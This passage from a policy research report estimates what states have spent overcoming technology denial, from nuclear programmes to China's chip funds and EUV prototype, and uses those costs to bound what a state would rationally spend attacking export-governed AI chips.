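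The previous kind of machine uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The best version, immersion DUV, puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to make finer patterns. A factory can use it to make "7 nm" chips by exposing the same layer of the chip several times (the numbers are names for generations, and smaller means newer). Chinese chipmakers can still buy an older immersion model under Dutch licences, but not the newer ones. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

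As with CoCom, the American controls work only if allied governments join in. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would pressure them to do so. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to five leading Chinese companies, ban servicing of the machines they already own, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to align their rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France and three other EU countries backed Dutch opposition to the bill on 30 November. A week later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might not pass it in 2026.

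### How the Big Fund works

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is a series of three state-backed investment companies. Each company's shareholders commit a fixed sum, called the registered capital, and pay it in over time. The finance ministry and the investment arm of China Development Bank, a state lender, are major shareholders in all three. Other state companies also invested, including the tobacco monopoly. The six largest state banks joined the third fund, together committing 114 billion yuan, a third of its capital.

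| Fund | Founded | Capital (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 138.7 |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 |
| Total | | 686.7 |

The fund mostly buys shares in chip companies rather than giving them grants. In June 2026, for example, it became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker (Cao 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). Companies don't have to repay this money on a schedule, as they would a loan, and the state gets a share of any profits.

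The total of 686.7 billion yuan adds up commitments, and the managers of the third fund can spread their investments over many years. The first fund began selling some of its stakes around the end of 2019. If it reinvests the proceeds, the same yuan can pay for two projects, and if the stakes do well enough, the final cost to the state could be zero. The dollar figure also depends on the exchange rate, and at the July 2026 rate it would be about $101 billion.

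Very little of the early money went toward replacing foreign machines. By commonly cited Chinese tallies, about two-thirds of the first fund's investment went to chip factories and only about 6 percent to companies that make equipment and materials. Six percent of the fund's 138.7 billion yuan in capital is roughly 8 billion yuan. Many of the factories make older types of chip, which the controls mostly don't restrict, for cars, appliances and phones.

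### Support outside the three funds

Much of China's support for chips comes from outside the fund. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, counted more than 15 local government chip funds in 2021, worth about $25 billion. It estimated that grants, equity investments and cheap loans added more than $50 billion. The association's members compete with Chinese companies and were seeking subsidies of their own, so they had an interest in a high figure.

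The three national funds and the local funds add up to $120 billion, and including the grants, equity and loans brings the total to $170 billion. This range may count some money twice, because local state companies are shareholders in the national funds. It also leaves out most local support since 2021 and all tax relief. Under rules from 2020, a factory making chips at 28 nm or finer can go ten years without paying corporate income tax, which could be worth a great deal, but only if the company is profitable.

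The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used a stricter method in a 2019 study of 21 large chip companies. It counted a state loan or investment as support only to the extent that the terms were better than a private lender or investor would have offered. It still found that support exceeded 30 percent of revenue at SMIC and at Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group. The OECD's method is better for measuring subsidies, but the full amount is more relevant for estimating what a state will put at risk, since a government that buys shares in a struggling chipmaker can lose its entire investment.

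New chip funds keep appearing. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) reports that China Life, a state insurer, was about to set up one worth $737 million. Chip companies launched another worth 3.91 billion yuan ($577 million), according to *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026). If a company invests money it received from the Big Fund in a fund like this, adding the two funds' totals counts that money twice. Both new funds are tiny compared with the national funds, so the error would be small.

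Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were considering 200 billion to 500 billion yuan in new chip incentives, separate from the Big Fund. The upper figure would exceed the third fund, but the package was only a proposal and should not be counted as committed money. The government's industry plan for 2026–30, released in September 2026, makes "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" the top priority for building industrial strength, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

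Chinese chipmakers bought a record $49.5 billion of factory equipment in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, the capital of all three funds would have covered less than two years of purchases. The state pays for part of this equipment through its shareholdings, but chipmakers also use their own revenue and borrow.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had finished a working prototype of an EUV machine early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not made any working chips. Reuters relied mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, who called it China's version of the Manhattan Project.

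Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are very hard to copy. ASML's version fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius. The plasma gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which the machine focuses with mirrors that each take months to make. Each machine has more than 100,000 components and costs around $250 million. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and it took almost two more decades and billions of euros before chipmakers used its machines commercially.

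The Chinese team could not make its prototype as small as ASML's machine, which is about the size of a school bus. The team built it many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. Its main weakness is the mirrors. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and the Chinese team has struggled to obtain comparable ones. A research institute in Changchun found a way to feed the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

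The government runs the project, and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinates the companies and research institutes involved. The work is secret from most of the people doing it, and teams do not know what other teams are working on. Some Huawei staff sleep at their workplaces during the week.

### Recruits, parts and a rough cost

Former ASML engineers worked on the prototype, and Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired, so they knew the technology but had fewer professional ties to keep them from joining. One recruit received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus, and then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

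In 2019, China began a national drive to recruit chip experts working in other countries. The lowest signing bonuses were 3–5 million yuan (roughly $420,000–700,000), and recruits also got help with buying a home. Bonuses of $700,000 for a hundred recruits would total $70 million, less than a third of the price of one EUV machine. That is a low price for knowledge that ASML had spent decades building up. The drive resembles Iraq's use of German centrifuge experts, except that China also had thousands of engineers who could learn from the recruits.

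Legal action did little to help ASML. In 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support.

Parts came from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, and intermediary companies sometimes hid the real buyer. The prototype also uses restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon, though Canon said it was not aware of this. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography machine components, with a camera filming each desk, and get a bonus if they succeed.

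China's purchase of second-hand parts is similar to Pakistan's purchase of centrifuge parts and has the same limit. Such parts can keep a prototype running, but building dozens of machines requires a steady supply. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and its contracts bar the core ones from selling EUV components to anyone else.

Staff numbers allow a rough estimate of the cost. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 3,000 researchers are said to work on the programme. Assuming each costs $100,000 to $200,000 a year including equipment, the total would be $300 million to $600 million a year, or $2 billion to $4 billion over the six years that led to the prototype. The team was probably smaller at first, which would make the true cost lower, but the estimate leaves out most of what outside suppliers spent. The reported workforce is three times as large as the one RAND assumes for its most capable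 attacker.

With open access, China could have bought 8 to 16 finished EUV machines for $2 billion to $4 billion. Being denied them has probably hurt China more through lost time than through added expense. It has been without EUV since at least 2019, when the United States got the Netherlands to block a sale, and despite its spending since then, it still can't make chips with an EUV machine.

### When the machine might make chips

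The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Both dates are for a few working chips, which would show that the machine functions. Mass production would also require it to print thousands of wafers reliably and at an acceptable cost.

Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, estimate when China might reach that second stage by comparing its progress with ASML's. One of their methods starts from the latest machine, the Shenzhen prototype, which they judge to be about as advanced as the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. Adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

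The other method is based on how long the whole industry took. Commercial EUV development began in 1997, 23 years before TSMC's 5 nm chips. Adding 23 years to 2015, the year of China's "Made in China 2025" plan, gives 2038. Adding them to 2021, when the Chinese effort became serious, gives 2044.

| Milestone in commercial production | From China's latest machine | From the industry's history |
|---|---|---|
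| 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion DUV | 2033–36 | 2032–38 |
| 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV | 2037–39 | 2038–44 |

These are starting points based on a single company, and Low and colleagues give several reasons to adjust them. China knows which approach worked, so it can skip dead ends such as the liquid xenon that ASML tried before tin. It has state funding, can steal trade secrets, and may get a lot of help from AI in simulation and software. But its suppliers are less experienced, and Chinese companies have barely started on some of the special chemicals that EUV requires.

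Soviet scientists had the American bomb design and still took about as long as the Americans to get from a first chain reaction to a test, so knowing how EUV machines work may save China less time than expected. EUV also depends on manufacturing skill that can't be learned from documents. A commercial Chinese machine therefore seems more likely in the mid-to-late 2030s than around 2030, although faster AI progress could bring it forward.

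Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in November 2026 that a lack of EUV left China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, according to *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. He had given the same range in 2024. In *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026), a senior Zeiss manager put China's lag in chipmaking equipment at about 15 years. Both companies sell into this market and want looser controls, and sales to China look safer if China is far behind. Still, their figures are close to what Low and colleagues found using a different method.

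### News since the prototype

Since the Reuters report, the most concrete progress has been in immersion DUV machines, the older technology. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported in July 2026, citing a source, that a state-owned company called Aishengna was producing them. Aishengna had taken in teams from SMEE, the older state lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. It reportedly planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 a year.

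Shanghai state companies backed Aishengna with 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, in registered capital. This is one of the few public figures for lithography alone, and equals about 1 percent of the capital of the three national funds. Aishengna's machines still depend on Japanese components, and late deliveries have limited production to about five machines this year, according to Tom's Hardware. Potkin's source said the company's machine is also far from matching ASML's and needs further testing.

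In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. It produced 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. A separate group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts by another method. At low power, each wafer takes longer to expose, so a machine that works in a laboratory can be too slow to be useful in a factory.

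Langdao Silex promised a commercial product in three to five years, but experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thought such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington that the controls were pointless. Another, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University, said state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and can attract more funding by publicising prototypes.

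SMEE presented a 28 nm machine in 2023, but no factory has used it. In November 2026, SMEE said that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chip-printing machines were domestic and that they were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Orders from chipmakers would be stronger evidence of progress, because a machine made entirely of Chinese parts is of little use if it prints too slowly or inaccurately.

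The Shenzhen project publishes nothing. As far as outsiders knew, its prototype had still not exposed a wafer by August 2026.

### What the rest of the money has produced

China has made more progress in other chipmaking equipment than in lithography. Chinese companies supplied 35 percent of the equipment that the country's chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above the government's target of 30 percent. Their share passed 40 percent for etching machines and for machines that deposit thin films on wafers. It was only 18 percent for lithography machines, most of which were for older chips and packaging.

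The Big Fund was originally meant to help raise China's self-sufficiency in chips to 40 percent in 2020 and 70 percent in 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026). The market research firm IC Insights put the actual figure for 2020 at about 16 percent, or about 6 percent excluding foreign-owned factories in China.

The effect of the controls is clearest in AI chips. China's most advanced generation in volume production is still 7 nm, which TSMC reached in 2018, and TSMC now makes 2 nm chips. SMIC has gone somewhat beyond 7 nm in a phone processor for Huawei, but Low and colleagues report that too few of its more advanced chips work. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its AI chip for 2026 would perform a quadrillion eight-bit operations a second, about half as many as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

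China's output of AI chips is also limited. A senior US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. Nvidia sells millions of much faster chips a year. Chinese developers have more computing power than domestic production provides, because they also use smuggled chips and rent foreign ones.

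China has done better in memory chips. YMTC, founded in 2016, was selling storage chips with 232 layers of cells by late 2022, about when the market leaders reached that level. CXMT, founded the same year, began selling the current standard of computer memory around the end of 2024, about four years after the first company did. Neither was supplying much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need when the United States restricted sales of it to China in December 2024. Both companies had relied on imported equipment, so their success is weaker evidence of what Chinese engineers can do without foreign machines than of what they can do with them.

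### Hongxin and the corruption cases

The best-known failure is Hongxin, a company founded in Wuhan in 2017 to make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. Its founders had no real experience in the industry, but they won the support of a district government and hired a former senior TSMC executive to run the company. They announced an investment of 128 billion yuan, nearly the size of the first Big Fund, but only about 15 billion had been invested by the end of 2019.

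Hongxin bought an advanced ASML machine, then used it as security for a bank loan. The company never produced a commercial chip. It ran out of money in 2020, and the local government took it over and dismissed the staff. Counting the announced investment would overstate the spending more than eightfold. The failure had little to do with export controls, since the company had obtained its most important machine.

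In July 2022 Chinese authorities began corruption investigations into Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed the fund's investments. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, which had defaulted on its debts in 2020. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for crimes including embezzlement.

It is hard to say how much of the fund's money was wasted. Unigroup was the parent of YMTC, one of the fund's most successful investments, so a badly run group could still produce good technology. Some money was also wasted without any crime, because several companies had been working on the same machines. In March 2026 the heads of several leading chip companies described China's equipment industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" and called for consolidation. Aishengna may be a result of that push for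 consolidation. Competition between teams helped the Soviet bomb project find better machines, but Iraq's rival teams mainly competed for the same few experts.

### Whether the controls provoked the spending

According to Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026), critics of the controls argue that they force Chinese companies to innovate and so help China in the long run. Fouquet similarly thinks that excessive restrictions may push Chinese companies to invest more in their own research, and that it is wiser to keep selling them older technology.

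China had ambitious plans for chipmaking well before the main export controls. It founded SMEE in 2002 to build lithography machines and renewed the effort in 2008. It launched the first Big Fund in 2014 and made EUV a goal in 2015. The United States began pressing the Dutch over EUV in 2018 and imposed sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022.

The later funds were larger, possibly in response to the controls, but China's economy had also grown. The first fund's capital equalled about 0.22 percent of China's GDP in the year it was founded, the second's 0.21 percent and the third's 0.26 percent. Each fund invests over several years, so annual spending was a smaller share. If the third fund had been the same share of GDP as the first, it would have had about 290 billion yuan instead of 344 billion. On this crude measure, the controls could explain around 50 billion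 yuan ($7 billion) of the increase. The true effect could be larger, because a mature industry might otherwise have needed less state money by then, and because the measure leaves out spending by local governments and companies like Huawei.

There is much better evidence that the controls changed what China spent money on. Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in September 2020 and turned to building up Chinese equipment makers. SiCarrier, an equipment company with close ties to Huawei, appeared in 2021, and Yuliangsheng followed in 2022. The third Big Fund is now shifting money toward lithography and chip-design software, two areas where China depends most on foreign suppliers.

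The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers customers. Chipmakers had little reason to risk production on a domestic machine while they could buy a better one from ASML. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use homegrown lithography. In 2025 SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine. Since the end of that year, the government has required chipmakers that add capacity to get at least half the equipment for it from Chinese suppliers.

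Relaxing the controls might not reverse this. When President Trump lifted a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, the Chinese government reportedly told its technology companies to boycott Nvidia's chips. Chinese leaders may have concluded that a supplier who cut them off once could do so again. A government that is offered governed AI chips could reason the same way and spend money on replacing them as well as attacking them.

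The controls have also slowed China down, even if they made it spend more. Reuters' sources inside the EUV project said export restrictions had delayed self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. China may have to keep up the extra spending for another decade before it has the kind of machine that ASML's other customers could buy in 2019, so the spending alone does not show that the controls failed.

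## The cases compared in common units

China's three national chip funds have about 30 to 60 times as much capital as its EUV project has probably cost, although both are partly responses to foreign controls. To allow comparison with programmes from the 1940s and 1980s, the table gives amounts in 2025 dollars, adjusted using the US GDP price index. Cells are empty where the evidence does not support even a rough figure.

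| Case | Programme cost | Highest yearly share of GDP | Acquisition cost | People | Years | Form of denial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $28–42 billion | 0.4% | None | 125,000 at peak | 3 | None | Working bombs |
| Soviet bomb | | 0.6–0.8%, investment only | | 595,000 in the early 1950s | 4 | Secrecy, control of uranium | Working bomb |
| Ryad computers | | | | 20,000 scientists and engineers | 5 | Export controls | 1,700 computers by 1975, 7–8 years behind IBM |
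| Soviet collection of Western technology | | 0.1% | $4.6 billion a year set aside | 2,500 officers | | Secrecy, export controls | A third of requests met each year |
| East German one-megabit chip | | | $10 million for Zeiss | | 2.5 | Export controls | Samples at 100 times the Western cost |
| Pakistan | $1.5–3.3 billion | 0.2–0.5% on average | | | 7–9 | Export controls, sanctions | Enough uranium for a bomb |
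| Libya | | | At least $0.2 billion | | 8 | Embargo, seizures | No enriched uranium |
| Iraq | $2–7 billion | | | 7,000–27,000 | 10 | Export controls, bombing | No bomb |
| China's chip funds | $115 billion committed | Below 0.3% | | | 12 so far | Export controls | 7 nm chips in volume |
| China's EUV project | $2–4 billion | 0.0015–0.003% | | 3,000 | 6 | Ban on sales | Prototype, no chips |

The years run from the start of serious state backing to the first result, or to the end of the programme if it produced none. For the Manhattan Project, the low figure extends the Congressional Research Service's price index to 2025, and the high one starts from Wellerstein's estimate based on labour costs. Pakistan's range covers the whole weapons effort to 1984, of which Kahuta accounted for perhaps $0.7–1.5 billion. Iraq's range leaves out Kay's upper estimate, which would be about $24 billion today.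 The Chinese funds total more than the usually cited $95 billion because each is converted at the exchange rate of its founding year and then adjusted for inflation.

Iraq probably spent about as much as Pakistan, or more, and did not get a bomb. Across these cases, a programme's cost is a poor predictor of whether it worked.

### Roubles and East German marks

The Soviet bomb has no dollar figure because no available conversion from rubles is good enough. Artemov cites estimates that the first Soviet bomb cost about as much as the first American one, which would imply $28–42 billion, but he calls them very approximate. At the official exchange rate, the atomic industry's capital plan for 1950–54 alone would come to more than $60 billion.

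Roubles from different periods are not comparable either, because in 1961 the Soviet government replaced every ten old roubles with one new one. The 10 billion roubles that Dorodnitsyn forecast for Ryad in 1967 would have been 100 billion old roubles. That is nearly four times the atomic capital plan, which is another reason to doubt his forecast.

Expressing the Soviet bomb project's cost as a share of GDP avoids converting roubles to dollars. The table's 0.6–0.8 percent assumes that the project took 3–4 percent of state investment and that investment was a fifth of output. Artemov notes that the true cost was higher, because the percentages leave out what supplier ministries invested from their own budgets. A share calculated in roubles is still uncertain, but a dollar figure would be more so. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* makes this argument about Soviet military spending in general.

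The VPK was the commission that ordered Western technology, and the table uses the CIA's conversion of the VPK's fund into dollars. The 0.1 percent figure is based on an assumed Soviet output of around 600 billion roubles in 1980.

The "billions" of marks that East Germany spent on microelectronics are too vague a figure to convert to dollars, even at the unofficial exchange rate. The $10 million for the Stasi's deliveries to Zeiss is easier to calculate because their value was estimated in West German marks.

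### Buying a technology and making it work

Where the evidence allows a comparison, states spent far more on making a technology work than on obtaining it. Spying probably cost well under 1 percent of what the Soviet Union spent on its atomic industry, and the material the Stasi gave Zeiss was worth less than 2 percent of East Germany's spending on microelectronics. The VPK's fund was large, but more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects benefited each year, according to *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, a press report on the 1985 paper. The fund therefore came to less than $1 million per project in 2025 prices.

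Libya, by contrast, spent mostly on acquisition and did little of the work needed to use what it bought. Pakistan was somewhere in between. Its centrifuge designs cost almost nothing, but it bought many of the parts abroad, and nobody has separated those purchases from what it spent at home. Countries with weaker industries seem to spend a larger share of their budgets on acquisition, though three or four cases are too few to establish a rule.

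### Parallel methods and rising costs

The United States, the Soviet Union, Pakistan and Iraq all tried more than one way to make bomb material. This worked well for the United States and the Soviet Union, which could staff several large plants at once. Iraq tried at least five enrichment methods and spread a few hundred key people too thinly. The planners of Ryad instead chose a single design because IBM had already shown that it worked.

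Early estimates were usually too low, but programmes dealt with the shortfall differently. The Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its original estimate, and the US government paid. The Soviet government raised its atomic capital plan and then exceeded it. In a conference paper on Soviet planning, Artemov writes that the budget covered the atomic project "according to actual need", and that the state bank gave the project's organisations a special line of credit, which the treasury later repaid.

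In the Ryad programme, shortages of money and staff more often meant that planned computers never appeared than that the budget grew. China missed its chip self-sufficiency targets and also increased its funding.

### Threats and expected revenue

Fear of a rival explains the spending on bombs better than expected income does. Roosevelt's advisers thought Germany might be ahead, and Pakistan had just lost a war to India. Artemov concludes that Soviet leaders thought the strategic benefits of nuclear weapons outweighed every possible cost.

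The United States also treated energy research as urgent, and President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent an average of $7 billion a year on energy technology in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. That matched Apollo's yearly average and exceeded the Manhattan Project's $4 billion a year. But spending never rose above 0.1 percent of GDP, and it fell steadily in the 1980s. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which was supposed to back projects too risky for private companies, closed in 1986, partly because energy had become cheaper.

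The Congressional Research Service gives three reasons for the difference. The energy threat was mainly economic rather than military. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, while energy research had several that sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the moon landing, whereas new energy technology had to sell on the market.

A government at war may also find a huge project easy to afford. Brookings estimates that the United States spent $64 billion in 1996 dollars on tanks in the Second World War, about three times what it had spent on the bomb by August 1945. The whole war cost $3.3 trillion, of which the bomb was about 0.6 percent.

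Leaders can also see an export industry as a matter of national survival. East Germany wanted its own chips partly to keep its machine tools competitive abroad. In May 1988 the party leadership, replying to its planning chief, Gerhard Schürer, in a dispute over economic policy, defended investment in microelectronics as "a strategic task of the first rank" (online archive Chronik der Mauer). Expected revenue and a sense of threat are therefore hard to separate in cases like this one and China's chip funds.

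### A few working units or mass production

A bomb programme needs only a few working devices. The United States had made four by August 1945, according to Brookings. A state that needs so few can tolerate a lot of waste, as the Soviet Union did when it lost more than half of its first plutonium metal in fabrication.

A computer industry has to make thousands of cheap, reliable machines while its rivals keep bringing out better ones. The Soviet Union did not make enough circuits for the Ryad computers it had planned, and East Germany's one-megabit chips cost far too much to help its exporters.

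Poor Soviet industry does not fully explain the difference. Artemov cites estimates that, once both countries were making bombs in series, each Soviet bomb cost about as much as an American one, but an ES-1030 computer cost about five times as much as the similar IBM model at the official exchange rate. One likely reason is that the Soviet Union needed far fewer bombs than computers. It had about 150 warheads in 1954 and 660 in 1957. Another is that the bomb project could take almost any people or materials it wanted, which a government can allow for only a few goals at a time. Artemov notes that even Soviet missiles and military electronics, which the same committee oversaw from the early 1950s, received only part of this special treatment.

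The small number of bombs can make the task look easier than it was, because producing the material for them is a kind of mass production. Kahuta needed large numbers of centrifuges. Libya and Iraq sought only a few bombs, but neither got even a small group of centrifuges working together.

People close to China's EUV project in Shenzhen expect its first working chips around 2030, while commercial production seems more likely in the mid-to-late 2030s. If both forecasts are right, China will need roughly another five to ten years to go from a few chips to mass production.

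### What denial added

Only a few cases offer the comparison with open access that an estimate of the cost of denial requires.

| Case | Comparison with open access | Extra money | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nobody denied it anything | None | None |
| Soviet bomb | None exists | Unknown, mostly for uranium mining | Unknown |
| Ryad computers | Licensed Western designs, price unknown | Unknown | At most 7–8 years |
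| Soviet and East German collection | Legal purchases, prices mostly unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pakistan | French plutonium plant for $60 million | About $0.5 billion or more | Perhaps 2 years |
| Libya | None exists | Unknown | Unknown |
| Iraq | None exists | Unknown | Unknown |
| China's chip funds | Later funds at the first fund's share of GDP | About $7 billion | Unknown |
| China's EUV project | Buying machines from ASML | Up to $2–4 billion so far | 7 years so far, perhaps more than 15 |

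Each figure has a serious weakness. Pakistan wanted centrifuges whether or not it got the French plant, and the estimate of a two-year delay comes from an official who had some interest in giving a high figure. China might have spent some of the $2–4 billion on EUV even with open access.

The lag in Soviet computers is the hardest to interpret, because poor materials and planning would have held the industry back even without export controls.

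The evidence on time is somewhat better than the evidence on money. Denial seems to have delayed Pakistan's bomb by a couple of years at most, but it has kept China from getting EUV machines for seven years so far. This is likely because Pakistan could buy parts for its plant from many suppliers, whereas only ASML makes EUV machines. The Soviet case doesn't show how much delay denial causes, because theft may have made up for the time lost to secrecy and the uranium shortage.

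### Applying past shares to today's economies

In a $20 trillion economy, the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 percent, would be $80 billion a year. A $1 billion operation, the most that RAND allows its top attacker, would be 0.005 percent of one year's GDP. The $80 billion would pay for 80 such operations.

This example is close to China's position, since its GDP was about 140 trillion yuan, or roughly $20 trillion, in 2025. Spending 0.4 percent of that for a single year would cost 560 billion yuan, more than the third Big Fund's entire capital of 344 billion. At Pakistan's historical share of 0.2–0.5 percent, China would spend $40–100 billion a year. Pakistan kept up its effort for about a decade, which would cost China $400 billion to $1 trillion.

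The same share of a smaller economy yields much less money. Pakistan's GDP is now around $400 billion, so the 0.2–0.5 percent that it spent in the 1970s and 1980s would now come to $0.8–2 billion a year. That would be enough each year to pay for about one or two of the largest operations that RAND describes.

| Source of the share | Share of GDP | Yearly sum in a $20 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
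| Soviet bomb, investment only | 0.6–0.8% | $120–160 billion |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $80 billion |
| Pakistan's weapons effort, average | 0.2–0.5% | $40–100 billion |
| American energy research, peak year | 0.1% | $20 billion |
| One $1 billion operation | 0.005% | $1 billion |
| China's EUV project, average | 0.0015–0.003% | $0.3–0.6 billion |

China's EUV project is the only case here in which a very large economy tried to overcome one specific barrier. It took less than a hundredth of the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project did, although Chinese leaders give it high priority. They may have been unwilling to spend more, but it is at least as likely that more money would not have helped much, because few people know how to make the mirrors and other difficult parts. The cost estimate is rough, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, the project's share of GDP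 would be less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's.

### Current spending on AI computing

Private spending on AI is now larger than any of these yearly sums. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026. That equals about 3 percent of US GDP, more than seven times the Manhattan Project's peak share, although the AI figure includes spending outside the US. The $80 billion a year in the example would be about 8 percent of that spending, and a $1 billion operation would equal about nine hours of it.

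The companies are investing mostly because they expect revenue, so spending on this scale does not require a military threat. But the spending may not last, since it already takes up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits, according to Epoch AI.

Individual AI companies also spend sums that once only governments could afford. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use one xAI data centre, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of another. At that price, $1 billion would cover about 24 days of use, though Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual rate.

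State spending is harder to compare, because governments pay for chip factories, research and subsidies as well as computers. China's third chip fund has about $48 billion. If all of it were invested over five years, that would be less than $10 billion a year, or about 1 percent of worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres. Berg and Ho report that a US advisory commission on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI its top recommendation to Congress in November 2024. They calculated that an effort on the scale of NASA at the height of Apollo would cost $244 billion a year. By May 2026, worldwide private spending was running at about four times that amount.

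## From the cost of a programme to a budget for breaking chips

The argument from past spending to an attacker's budget has three steps. States have spent billions of dollars on strategic technologies. Some may value AI computing as highly as they valued those technologies. Those states would therefore spend comparable sums to unlock governed chips.

The first step is well supported, but the cost of each nuclear programme covered an entire technology. China's EUV project, at $2–4 billion, is a closer parallel to an attack on governed chips because it targets a single barrier.

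The second step is plausible but harder to establish. American politicians talk as if AI were that important. "Losing this race is not an option," Senator Tim Scott said when he opened a hearing on chip exports in December 2026 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Governments have acted with less urgency. In 2026 the United States let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue, and Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). Stalin's government took uranium wherever it could find it, and a government that valued AI chips as highly would presumably buy every one on offer. China may be holding back to protect its own chipmakers, and it might change its mind in a crisis.

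The third step is the weakest, because a state that values a goal at $30 billion will not pay $30 billion for one way of reaching it if another way costs less. Roosevelt might have paid far more than $1 billion for enriched uranium, but he would not have built three plants if someone had been selling it for less than the plants cost.

### The ceiling on rational spending

A government that compares its options should spend no more on an attack than the lesser of two amounts:

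(a) the value of the computing it would gain × the rise in its chance of getting that computing

(b) the cost of the cheapest other route to the same computing by the same date

Suppose, as an invented example, that a state values a large cluster of unlocked chips at $50 billion, and that an attack would raise its chance of getting that much computing in time from 20 percent to 60 percent. The attack is then worth up to 40 percent of $50 billion, or $20 billion. If smugglers could reliably deliver the same computing by the same date for $12 billion, the attack would be worth at most $12 billion.

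The limit is lower still if the attack might fail, because the state would then have to pay the smugglers anyway. An attack with an even chance of success would save the state $6 billion on average, so it should spend no more than that on the attack. If the smugglers needed three years longer, smuggling would no longer be an equivalent alternative, and (a) would become the limit again.

The calculation should include only the extra value of unlocking a chip. A governed chip is already useful for the ordinary work its licence allows, so the attack adds only the uses that the licence forbids.

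Governments can exceed the ceiling. The United States kept paying for the Manhattan Project after it learned that Germany had no bomb, partly because so much of the work was already done. The ceiling is still useful because outsiders can partly estimate (b), while they have no way to look up what computing is worth to a government.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China as much computing power as 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

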